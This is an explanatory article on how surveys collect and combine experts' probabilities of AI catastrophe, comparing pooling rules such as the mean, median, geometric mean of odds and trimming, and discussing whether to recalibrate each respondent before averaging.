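# Correcting individual experts before combining their probabilities of AI catastrophe

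## How probabilities of AI catastrophe are collected and combined

Artificial intelligence (AI) has never caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can work out how likely one is by counting past cases. Published estimates come mostly from surveys of several thousand AI researchers or from panels of specialists and practised forecasters. Each respondent gives a probability, such as a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The research group then pools the answers, or combines them into a single probability, usually by taking the median (the middle answer when they are ranked) or the mean (the average).

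Respondents' probabilities for the same event often differ by a factor of ten to a hundred. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2050 was 1.1% among AI specialists and 0.03%, about 37 times lower, among general forecasters with strong records. Individuals can differ by more than these medians do. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with its organisers, also collected estimates from outside it. For 2120 these range from 0.0005% (Fodor) to 10% (the philosopher Toby Ord), though Ord was estimating the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a broader event than extinction.

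Differences in definition explain some of this disagreement, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that they do not explain all of it. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different views about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

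The choice among these estimates matters to anyone who uses them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers racing to build advanced AI and compares that race with a common rule for all of them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the common rule lowers the probability by 69 percentage points. If the chance is 25%, the rule lowers it by only 21 points. The 25% figure is the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give lower medians, of 5 to 10%.

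An organiser can pool such scattered answers unchanged, or first estimate how far and in which direction each respondent tends to err and correct for it. Other proposals are to adjust only the pooled figure, to give more weight to people with good records, to judge respondents without waiting for outcomes, or to publish no single number. The debate draws on a few surveys and a few statistical ideas.

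### The main surveys and panels

The 37-fold gap comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. A little over half of its 169 participants were experts on AI or other subjects. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate on earlier forecasting questions, mostly short-run ones about geopolitics and economics. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and written reasons in teams, and the institute offered prizes for good reasons.

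The institute could not wait for the outcomes of questions about years after 2030, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. These predictions of other people's answers are called meta-predictions, and the closest ones earned the best scores.

The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among the AI specialists. For extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The 12% comes from only 30 specialists and the 3% from 29. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters among the participants but 88 among those who answered the AI questions. The participants had also spent months reading each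 other's arguments, which makes their answers more considered than replies to a questionnaire but less independent. Anyone who later tries to correct them one at a time may mistake the influence of a teammate's argument for a respondent's own error.

The same institute now surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way as the XPT, as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% assuming slow AI progress and 10% assuming rapid progress.

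LEAP's respondents also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. The superforecasters' median was higher than the experts', the reverse of the XPT, so their low XPT answers probably did not come from a general habit of giving low numbers on anything to do with AI.

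Some percentages from such a panel are predictions about the panel itself, not probabilities of events. In an earlier wave, the institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked respondents what share of the panel would later pick each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In November 2025, a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the post presenting the panel, objected that nobody could derive a probability from such a question. The institute agreed to change its wording, and its report now describes the 23% as a meta-prediction about the panel.

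The largest set of answers comes from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey included several versions of the extinction question, and respondents typed in their own numbers. The 1,321 answers to one version, on the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. This version had no end date and included futures in which humans survive but permanently lose control, so a researcher could consistently answer 5% here and much less to the XPT's extinction question.

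*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the estimates depend on who answers. It adapted the same question for the audience of a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell in the 40 to 60% band. The paper acknowledges that people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The wording also differed slightly, respondents chose from bands instead of giving their own numbers, and the survey took place more than two years later, after much further AI progress.

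The Grace survey is part of a series. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with the 2024 results still to come at the time of writing. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This opinion about policy can't be pooled with the probabilities, because someone could hold it whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 2% or 60%.

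*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe than any of these. The study, a joint project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, drew on 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). It followed the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and may then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

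On that definition, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10% by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. In that scenario, the figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. Five risks, including dangerous capabilities, stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed pragmatic countermeasures. All these probabilities are means of the panel's answers, and Saeri and colleagues warn that they summarise beliefs and are not frequencies checked against events. The probabilities also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon counts under both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks.

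| Respondents | Event | By | Pooled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% (medians) |
| XPT AI specialists, 2022 | AI catastrophe, same definition | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.35%, 5%, 12% (medians) |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% (medians) |
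| XPT AI specialists, 2022 | AI extinction, same definition | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.02%, 1.1%, 3% (medians) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid (medians) |
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | no date | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Specialists, Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks (means) |

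The estimate in the last row is much higher than the others, but it answers a different question. For 2030, the XPT's AI specialists gave 0.35%, while the MIT study's experts gave 21.5% for a single category of risk, about 60 times as much. The XPT's threshold was the death of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, which is roughly 800 times the MIT study's threshold for deaths. A purely financial loss could also meet the MIT study's definition. For scale, the FBI counted nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in the United States in 2025 alone. The two panels may not disagree at all. A statistician who used one procedure to remove personal error from both sets of answers would be mistaking a difference between the questions for errors by the experts.

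A single answer can also contain several judgements. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate Hadshar includes for comparison, reached a figure for 2070 by multiplying four probabilities:

- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of the relevant kind;
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them;
- 40% that it is much harder to build ones that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive to deploy;
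- 65% that some of them then seek power with severe results, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage.

The product is 13.5%, which Hadshar rounds to 14%. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith on three steps but gave the remaining one 10% instead of 40% would arrive at 3.4%. A survey that collected only final answers would show that the two estimates differ by a factor of four, but not which step caused the difference.

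### Odds, scores and kinds of error

Most methods for combining or correcting probabilities work on odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p). A probability of 10% is odds of 0.1/0.9, about 0.11, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 10% becomes −2.2, 50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes +2.2.

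Log odds suit rare events because they spread out small probabilities. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, about the same as a rise from 49% to 50%, but in log odds the first rise is 2.3 and the second is 0.04. This matches how most people would think about the two changes, since the first makes the risk ten times as large.

Measuring a forecaster's accuracy requires resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is known. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A respondent who says 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does, and a respondent who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

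A respondent is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events they give 10% happens. Calibration alone does not show that a person knows much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on half the mornings and 0% on the rest, and it rains on 60% of the first group of days and none of the second. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but far more useful, and has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.12 compared with 0.21.

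Information, bias and noise can all affect a respondent's answers. Information is the part of the variation in those answers that tracks whether events happen. Bias is a systematic tendency to answer too high or too low. For example, a respondent who always states twice the correct odds says 9.5% where 5% would be right. In log odds that bias is a constant shift of about 0.7, which anyone who knew its size could subtract. Noise is variation unrelated to whether the event happens, as when the same person says 7% on Monday and 3% on Friday with no news in between.

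When one respondent gives a 1% probability of AI catastrophe and another gives 30%, the gap could come from bias, noise or differences in information. The case for correcting individual experts depends on telling these apart, because removing bias and noise should bring the pooled figure closer to the truth, while removing information would discard what the experts were consulted for. Resolved questions are the normal way to separate the three, because only outcomes show which variation tracked events. Sarma and colleagues name a lack of resolved forecasts as a central weakness of attempts to predict advanced AI, and there are none for AI catastrophe itself.

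Some methods adjust probabilities after people have stated them. Recalibration uses a formula to bring stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies. If events that a group rated at 10% happened 20% of the time, the formula changes the group's later 10% forecasts to 20%. Extremizing moves a pooled probability further from a chosen starting point. If that point is 50%, as it usually is, a pooled 70% might become 80%, and 5% might become 2%.

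A natural alternative to extremizing away from 50% is to extremize away from the prior, the probability respondents would share before using their private information. If five economists have read the same textbook and, from the textbook alone, would each put the chance of a recession next year at 15%, their prior is 15%. For rare events, the choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the adjustment. Extremizing away from 50% lowers a pooled 5%, whereas extremizing away from a prior of 1% raises it.

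### A panel of five

The pooling rule alone can change a headline figure. For example, five hypothetical respondents might put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

The five answers sum to 66.1%, so their mean is 13.2%. The median, the third answer in order, is 5%. The geometric mean of odds takes longer to calculate because it averages the answers in log odds and converts the result back into a probability.

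| Answer | Odds, p/(1−p) | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −6.907 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.595 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.944 |
| 10% | 0.1111 | −2.197 |
| 50% | 1.0000 | 0.000 |

The log odds add up to −16.64, so their mean is −3.33. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of e^(−3.33), or 0.0358. A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the pooled probability is 0.0358/1.0358, or 3.5%. The name comes from a shorter description of the same calculation, which is to multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root.

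The same five answers therefore yield 13.2%, 5% or 3.5%, depending on the pooling rule. Real surveys also show such gaps. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median answer of 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The XPT and LEAP figures are medians and the MIT study's are means, so the pooling rule may explain part of the difference between those projects' results.

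The three rules differ in how much each respondent affects the result. The respondent at 50% supplies three quarters of the sum used to calculate the mean, and without that person the mean would be 4.0%. The respondent at 0.1% barely affects the mean, which would still be 13.2% if that answer had been one in a million. The median is the middle answer, so it would stay at 5% if the lowest answer had been one in a million or the highest had been 99%.

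The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and the lowest answers. Removing the respondent at 50% lowers it from 3.5% to 1.5%. Changing the lowest answer from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it from 3.5% to 0.9%, although the respondent may have had no better grounds for one of those numbers than for the other. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero whatever the other four people think, because its odds are zero and the rule multiplies the odds together. An organiser who uses this rule must therefore drop such an answer or replace it with a small positive number, and either choice already corrects an individual respondent.

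## The case for combining the answers as given

Supporters of combining the answers as given would limit corrections to unavoidable repairs, such as replacing a 0%. Their first argument is that averaging can cancel most individual errors. Suppose each respondent's log odds equal the right value plus a personal error, and that these errors are independent and zero on average. The typical error of the average then shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If each of the XPT's 30 AI specialists were typically off by 2 in log odds, about sevenfold in odds, their average would typically be off by 2/√30, or 0.37, which is a factor of 1.4. The organiser would not need to know who had erred or in which direction.

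Correcting experts individually requires estimating each person's bias, and every estimate has some error. To undo a respondent's habit of doubling the odds, the organiser must know that the habit exists and how strong it is. Halving the odds of someone without the habit introduces a twofold error. No one's answers about AI catastrophe have been scored, so the organiser cannot use them to tell who has the habit.

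A rule fixed in advance also keeps the organiser from discarding answers after reading them. Without one, the organiser could decide that the person at 50% in the panel of five is an alarmist and drop that answer, which would lower the mean from 13.2% to 4.0%. The choice of panel still affects the result. The XPT's two medians for catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%. If 88 people gave the first answer and 30 gave the second, the geometric mean of odds would be 3.4%. With equal numbers giving each answer, it would be 5.2%.

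### The forecast combination puzzle

The best evidence that estimated corrections can make a combined forecast worse comes from economics. Economists often have several forecasts of the same quantity, such as inflation, and a long record of each forecaster's accuracy. A plain average of the forecasts often does as well as or better than one that gives more weight to the better forecasters, even though the weighting should help in principle. James Stock and Mark Watson named this repeated finding the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

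Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, work through the usual explanation, which Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis gave in 2009. Take two unbiased forecasters whose errors have variances (average squared errors) σ₁² and σ₂², and a covariance σ₁₂, which measures how far the errors move together. The best weight on the first forecaster is

(σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂).

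For example, if two forecasters have unrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight on the first is 0.6, which gives the combined forecast an average squared error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weight reduces the error by only 4%. An estimated weight of 0.7 also gives 0.625, and an estimate further from 0.6 does worse than equal weights. By the standard formula for sampling error, it takes about two dozen past outcomes before the estimated weight beats equal weights on average. A panel of 30 people would require estimating 30 weights.

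*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews work in which weights estimated from real records are often further from the best weights than equal weights are. Elliott and Liao's *Combining Forecasts* (2025) finds that, under realistic patterns of error, even the true best weights may improve little on a simple average.

Frazier and colleagues add an explanation less favorable to equal weights: the usual statistical tests rarely detect gains from estimating the weights, even when those gains exist. In one of their simulations, the best weight on one of two forecasts was 0.25, yet a standard test of equal against estimated weights found a difference less than half the time at every sample size under 1,000 observations. They recommend fitting the forecasting models and the weights in a single step, which removes the puzzle in their example. This method can't be applied to human experts,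 because they can't be refitted as statistical models can.

The lack of outcomes for AI catastrophe makes the estimation problem worse, which favours equal weights. But much of the theory assumes that the individual forecasts are unbiased, and *From Many Models, One* (2025) points out that Elliott and Liao's analysis still does. Whether respondents' forecasts of AI catastrophe are unbiased is a large part of the dispute.

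There is also some evidence against equal weights. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, gave more weight to people who showed signs of good judgement, such as careful reasoning or a willingness to change their minds. On three sets of predictions, most of these methods beat both the simple average and the median, though most performed similarly to one another. They used these signs instead of test scores because scoring people takes far more test questions when the answers are probabilities than when they are quantities.

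### What averaging removes

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2023), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used a model to measure how much different pooling rules improve accuracy by reducing bias, reducing noise and adding information. Their data came from four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence community. Thousands of people answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months.

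Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Among forecasters without training, 30 days before the outcome, noise reduction improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07, while added bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02, for a net gain of about 0.05. The added bias arises near the ends of the probability scale. Noise can move a sound judgement of 2% much further up than down, so the average drifts towards 50%.

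Averaging on a stretched scale nearly fixes this. The study's version, the probit average, converts each probability to a position on a bell curve, averages the positions, and converts the result back to a probability. It is similar to the geometric mean of odds. Its gains came only from reducing noise, and it left bias and information roughly unchanged.

The results for superforecasters are the study's strongest support for combining answers without correcting them. The differences between the simple rules were small and not statistically significant. Averaging also did as well as methods fitted to past results, except shortly before the outcome. One fitted method, recalibration, seemed to add noise at the longer ranges, probably because it was fitted to chance patterns. However, these longer ranges were about two months, and no question in the study stayed open longer than 180 days.

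If averaging mostly removes noise, it does not correct errors the respondents share. When every specialist doubles the odds, the average has doubled odds too, whether there are 30 specialists or 3,000. Satopää and colleagues found something similar when they enlarged the crowd from 5 people to 75. The extra people reduced noise a little further but did not reduce the pull towards 50%.

Averaging also helps less when specialists' errors are even partly correlated. Specialists read the same papers and, in the XPT, each other's arguments. If their errors are still typically 2 in log odds but have a correlation of 0.3 as a result, the average of 30 specialists is typically off by a factor of 3.1 instead of 1.4. Adding an unlimited number of specialists would only reduce this to 3.0.

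A defender of plain averaging can accept all this and answer that nobody has measured the shared bias either. The XPT's superforecasters and specialists may be biased in opposite directions, or only one group may be biased, and there is no outcome to show which. This justifies leaving the average uncorrected, but it doesn't make the average more accurate.

### Mean, median or geometric mean of odds

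People who agree to combine the answers uncorrected still have to choose an average. The surveys mostly report medians, while many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, partly because it preserves the information in extreme answers. The arithmetic mean of the panel of five is almost the same however low the lowest answer is, even if that answer comes from an insider with private knowledge.

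The geometric mean of odds is also externally Bayesian, meaning that when respondents agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. If two respondents start at 10% and 1%, and both think a laboratory accident should triple the odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of odds gives 9.1% in either order. The mean of probabilities gives 14.9% if the organiser pools first and 14.0% if the respondents update first.

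Accuracy on resolved questions supports the same conclusion. In a 2014 study led by Satopää, with 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, the geometric mean of odds had better Brier scores than the mean or the median. A tally of about 850 resolved questions on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gave a Brier score of 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved all three scores by more than the gaps between them. Some of the geometric mean's advantage may come from underconfidence, because forecasters who are too cautious benefit from any rule that produces more extreme results.

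*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a widely discussed online post, mainly objects that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that do not sum to 100%. If three experts consider three events, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%, the geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling each figure to 33.3% fixes the total, but the probability of the first event then rises merely because the organiser also asked about the others. The mean of probabilities gives each event a third without rescaling.

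The post also argues that the mean is right when one expert has the correct picture and nobody knows which one. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent a $1 billion disaster, and one expert puts the chance of the disaster at 10% and the other at 0.001%. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of disaster is the mean, 5%, and the safeguard is worth about $50 million on average, so buying it is the right decision. The geometric mean of odds is 0.1%, which would put the safeguard's value at about $1 million, too little to justify buying it.

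The right way to combine the answers depends largely on where they come from. If they come from rival theories, only one of which is true, the mean of probabilities follows from the rules of probability. If each respondent has already weighed the arguments and gives a noisy estimate from much the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds has the better record. Answers about AI catastrophe look like a mixture of the two, since respondents have read many of the same arguments but some hold incompatible views of how AI will develop.

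Sometimes no average of the answers gives the right result. Suppose three players are dealt a jack, a queen and a king, one card each. The first two, who see only their own cards, are asked how likely it is that the third player has the highest card. If both say 50%, neither holds the king, so the third player must have it and the right pooled answer is 100%.

### Trimming, and one survey with six answers

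As a compromise, Samotsvety drops the highest and the lowest answer, then takes the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. On the panel of five, this leaves 1%, 5% and 10%, whose log odds average −3.25, giving a pooled figure of 3.7%. The untrimmed figure was 3.5%, so trimming hardly matters here. It matters more when one answer is extreme. For example, changing the lowest answer to one in a million cut the untrimmed figure to 0.9% but leaves the trimmed one at 3.7%.

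The drawback of trimming is that it discards the highest and lowest answers, however good the reasons behind them. Samotsvety used it to pool 11 members' forecasts of an AI takeover by 2100, which ranged from 3% to 91.5%, and got 25%. Among the five who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, the same procedure gave 14%. Satopää and colleagues found that trimming removed most of the bias that averaging added among untrained forecasters but made almost no difference among superforecasters. They also concluded that there is no principled way to choose the amount of trimming in advance from a single set of answers.

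A dispute over one small survey shows how much can depend on such choices. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a 2022 contest essay written under the username Froolow, Bates estimated a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), assuming someone builds it. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave a probability for each of six steps leading to catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's chain, and an overall probability.

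Bates got the 1.6% by picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplying the answers, and repeating this 5,000 times, then taking the geometric mean of odds of the products. Other ways of handling the same answers give very different figures.

| Treatment of the 42 people's answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall answers, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then the six results multiplied | 18.7% |
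| 5,000 random chains, mean of probabilities | 9.7% |
| 5,000 random chains after removing the most extreme answers, geometric mean of odds | about 7% |
| Each person's six answers multiplied, then the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| 5,000 random chains, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The low results come from chains with at least one very low answer, which is enough to make the whole product tiny. The geometric mean of odds gives these tiny products a lot of influence. Almost every respondent's own overall answer was above 1.6%.

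Critics objected that the headline figure of 1.6% contradicts the distribution behind it. Bates's analysis gave a 7.6% chance that the true risk is above 35%, and that possibility alone contributes at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. The critics are right about this. If the 5,000 products describe possible worlds, the overall probability is their mean, 9.7%. Bates cared more about the spread than the single figure, and argued that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%.

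Even the raw answers needed some correction. Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%, because the calculation cannot handle certainty. Other answers stayed the same, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%.

Each pooling rule therefore implies a judgement about which answers are mistaken. Changing an answer from one in a thousand to one in a million barely affects the mean but can shift the geometric mean of odds substantially. The median uses only the order of the answers, and trimming discards the two people furthest out. An organiser who applies any of these rules is correcting respondents according to where their answers fall in the ranking or on the scale. The remaining argument for a fixed rule is that it corrects everyone by the same formula, which the organiser can publish before seeing the answers.

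### Guarantees against the worst case

Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study rules for combining forecasts without judging the respondents, and ask how badly such a rule can do in the worst case. In their model, each of two experts sees a private clue and honestly reports a probability. They compare each rule with an ideal forecaster who sees both clues and knows exactly how they arise. A rule's regret is its expected squared error minus the ideal forecaster's.

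One proposed formula adds up the experts' log odds with fixed coefficients, and belongs to the same family as the geometric mean of odds. Its regret never exceeds 0.0255, provided the experts' two clues are unrelated once the underlying situation is fixed. Under those conditions, no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0234, and the older rules tested could exceed 0.03. This gives some support for working in log odds, and the formula needs no track records.

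For rare events the guarantee is too loose to help much. The XPT's two medians for catastrophe are 2.13% and 12%, and the squared difference between them is 0.0097. A rule could return one of these figures whenever the other was correct and still stay well within a limit of 0.0255.

The guarantee also depends on the condition about the clues. Chen and colleagues show that if the experts' evidence can overlap in any way, the best possible limit is 0.25, and a rule that ignores both experts and always answers 50% achieves it. An organiser who wants a better guarantee has to assume something about how the respondents' evidence is related.

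## The case for correcting each respondent first

The main reason to correct individual forecasts before combining them is that averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) divides a forecast's distance from the truth into bias and noise, which suggests removing the bias from each forecast and then combining the results.

Lee and Danileiko (2014), in *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates*, give a psychological version of the argument. An organiser wants to combine what people know, but the probabilities they state often distort it. People tend to state small probabilities too high and large ones too low. Lee and Danileiko asked 145 people to estimate 40 general-knowledge percentages, such as the share of the world's population that speaks English as a first language, and another 145 to estimate 40 football statistics. In their model,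 each person multiplies the right log odds by a personal factor and then adds noise. The estimated factors ran from about 0.95 (almost no distortion) down to 0.5 for general knowledge and 0.3 or 0.4 for football. Someone with a factor of 0.5 who knows the right answer is 1% would say 9.1%, before noise.

Undoing these distortions helped only slightly on general knowledge questions, where the corrected group answers were off by 12.5 percentage points on average and the plain median by 12.7. The improvement was larger on football questions. The experiments show that respondents distort probabilities differently, so one correction for everyone will be too strong for some and too weak for others.

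### A slope and a shift

The usual correction is a straight line in log odds:

corrected log odds = slope × stated log odds + shift

The shift moves every answer by the same distance. A shift of −0.69 halves the odds, so it undoes a habit of doubling them. The slope stretches or shrinks answers around 50%, where the log odds are 0. A slope above 1 suits a respondent who is too cautious, and a slope below 1 suits one who is overconfident. A slope of 1 with no shift changes nothing. (Extremizing away from 50% is the special case with a slope above 1 and no shift.)

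| Stated probability | Slope 1, shift −0.69 | Slope 2, no shift | Slope 0.5, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 82% | 98.8% | 75% |

The slope matters far more for rare events than for common ones. Changing it from 0.5 to 2 raises the corrected value of a stated 90% from 75% to 98.8%, but it reduces the corrected value of a stated 1% by a factor of about 900.

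To find the slope and shift, an analyst needs questions with known outcomes. For any candidate pair, the formula gives a corrected probability for each question. The analyst takes this probability for each event that happened, and one minus it for each event that didn't, and multiplies the results together. The best slope and shift give the largest product, which means they make the actual outcomes most probable.

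For example, suppose a respondent said 10% on 100 questions, of which 20 came true, and 50% on another 100, of which 40 came true. The stated probabilities have log odds of −2.20 and 0, and the observed frequencies have log odds of −1.39 and −0.41. The line through those two points has a slope of 0.45 and a shift of −0.41. With more than two different answers, usually no line passes through every point, so the procedure finds the line that fits best.

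The same line turns this respondent's 1% into 7.9%, although none of the 200 questions had an answer near 1%. Any correction of a very small probability of AI catastrophe would have the same weakness, unless the respondent had answered a great many questions about very unlikely events.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also gives the slope a statistical meaning. Its model has a bias term and a calibration coefficient for each expert. The coefficient acts as the slope and equals 2μ/σ², where μ is how far the expert's log odds typically move in the right direction from a baseline and σ² is their variance. An expert who typically moves by 1 with a variance of 2 has a coefficient of 1 and needs no correction to the slope. If the variance is 4, the coefficient falls to 0.5, and each movement should count for half as much. Noisier answers therefore lower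 the slope, just as overconfidence does. The two look alike in an expert's record because both put answers further from the baseline than the expert's knowledge justifies.

### A test on 176 questions

The best-known test of correcting people's probabilities before combining them is a 2014 study led by the psychologist Brandon Turner. On a website, 1,401 volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events, such as Greece defaulting on its debt in July 2011, and answered whichever questions they liked. Turner's team used 176 resolved questions, all asking whether something would happen by a certain date, and changed answers of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9% so that they could compute the log odds.

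The team compared the plain mean of the stated probabilities with five ways of correcting them. They fitted each method to 90% of the questions, used it to predict the other 10%, and repeated this ten times so that every question was predicted once. The score below for the plain mean is calculated from the other scores and the reported improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the plain mean |
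|---|---|---|
| Mean of the stated probabilities | about 0.153 | none |
| Average the probabilities, then correct the average | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct each answer with one shared slope and shift, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct each answer with one shared slope and shift, then average the log odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Correct each answer with the person's own slope and shift, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8.0% |
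| Correct each answer with the person's own slope and shift, then average the log odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

These are large gains for such a simple method. In the version that scored 0.112, the shared slope was 1.16 and the shift was −0.70, which roughly halves the odds. Together they turn a stated 10% into 3.8% and a stated 50% into 33%. The volunteers generally overestimated the chance that an event would happen. Most of the events did not happen, so a correction that lowers nearly every answer did well.

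The personal versions estimate a separate slope and shift for every volunteer. A volunteer with few resolved answers provides too little data to estimate these reliably, so the model treats everyone's slopes and shifts as draws from a common distribution and pulls poorly documented people towards the typical values. The two volunteers who had answered only one question each received nearly the same correction as the group. Volunteers with longer records needed different corrections. One needed low answers raised and high answers lowered, two needed the opposite, and another was already well calibrated.

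Even so, personal corrections added little. The best personal version had a slightly better average score than the best shared version, but the shared version came closer to the truth on 131 of the 176 questions. The personal version had the better average because it did much better on a small number of questions. When the team averaged probabilities instead of log odds, personal corrections did much worse than shared ones, with a gain of 8.0% compared with 19.7%.

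### Why the order makes no difference in log odds

The study's best-known result, the 26.7% improvement, looks like strong evidence for correcting people before averaging them. It is not, because averaging first gives exactly the same answer. Write Lᵢ for the log odds that respondent i states, a for the shared slope, b for the shared shift and n for the number of respondents. Correcting everyone and then averaging gives

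(1/n) Σ (a·Lᵢ + b) = a · (1/n) Σ Lᵢ + b

The right-hand side is the average of the uncorrected log odds, corrected once. An organiser could therefore take the geometric mean of the odds and apply the slope and shift to its logarithm, without correcting any individual answer.

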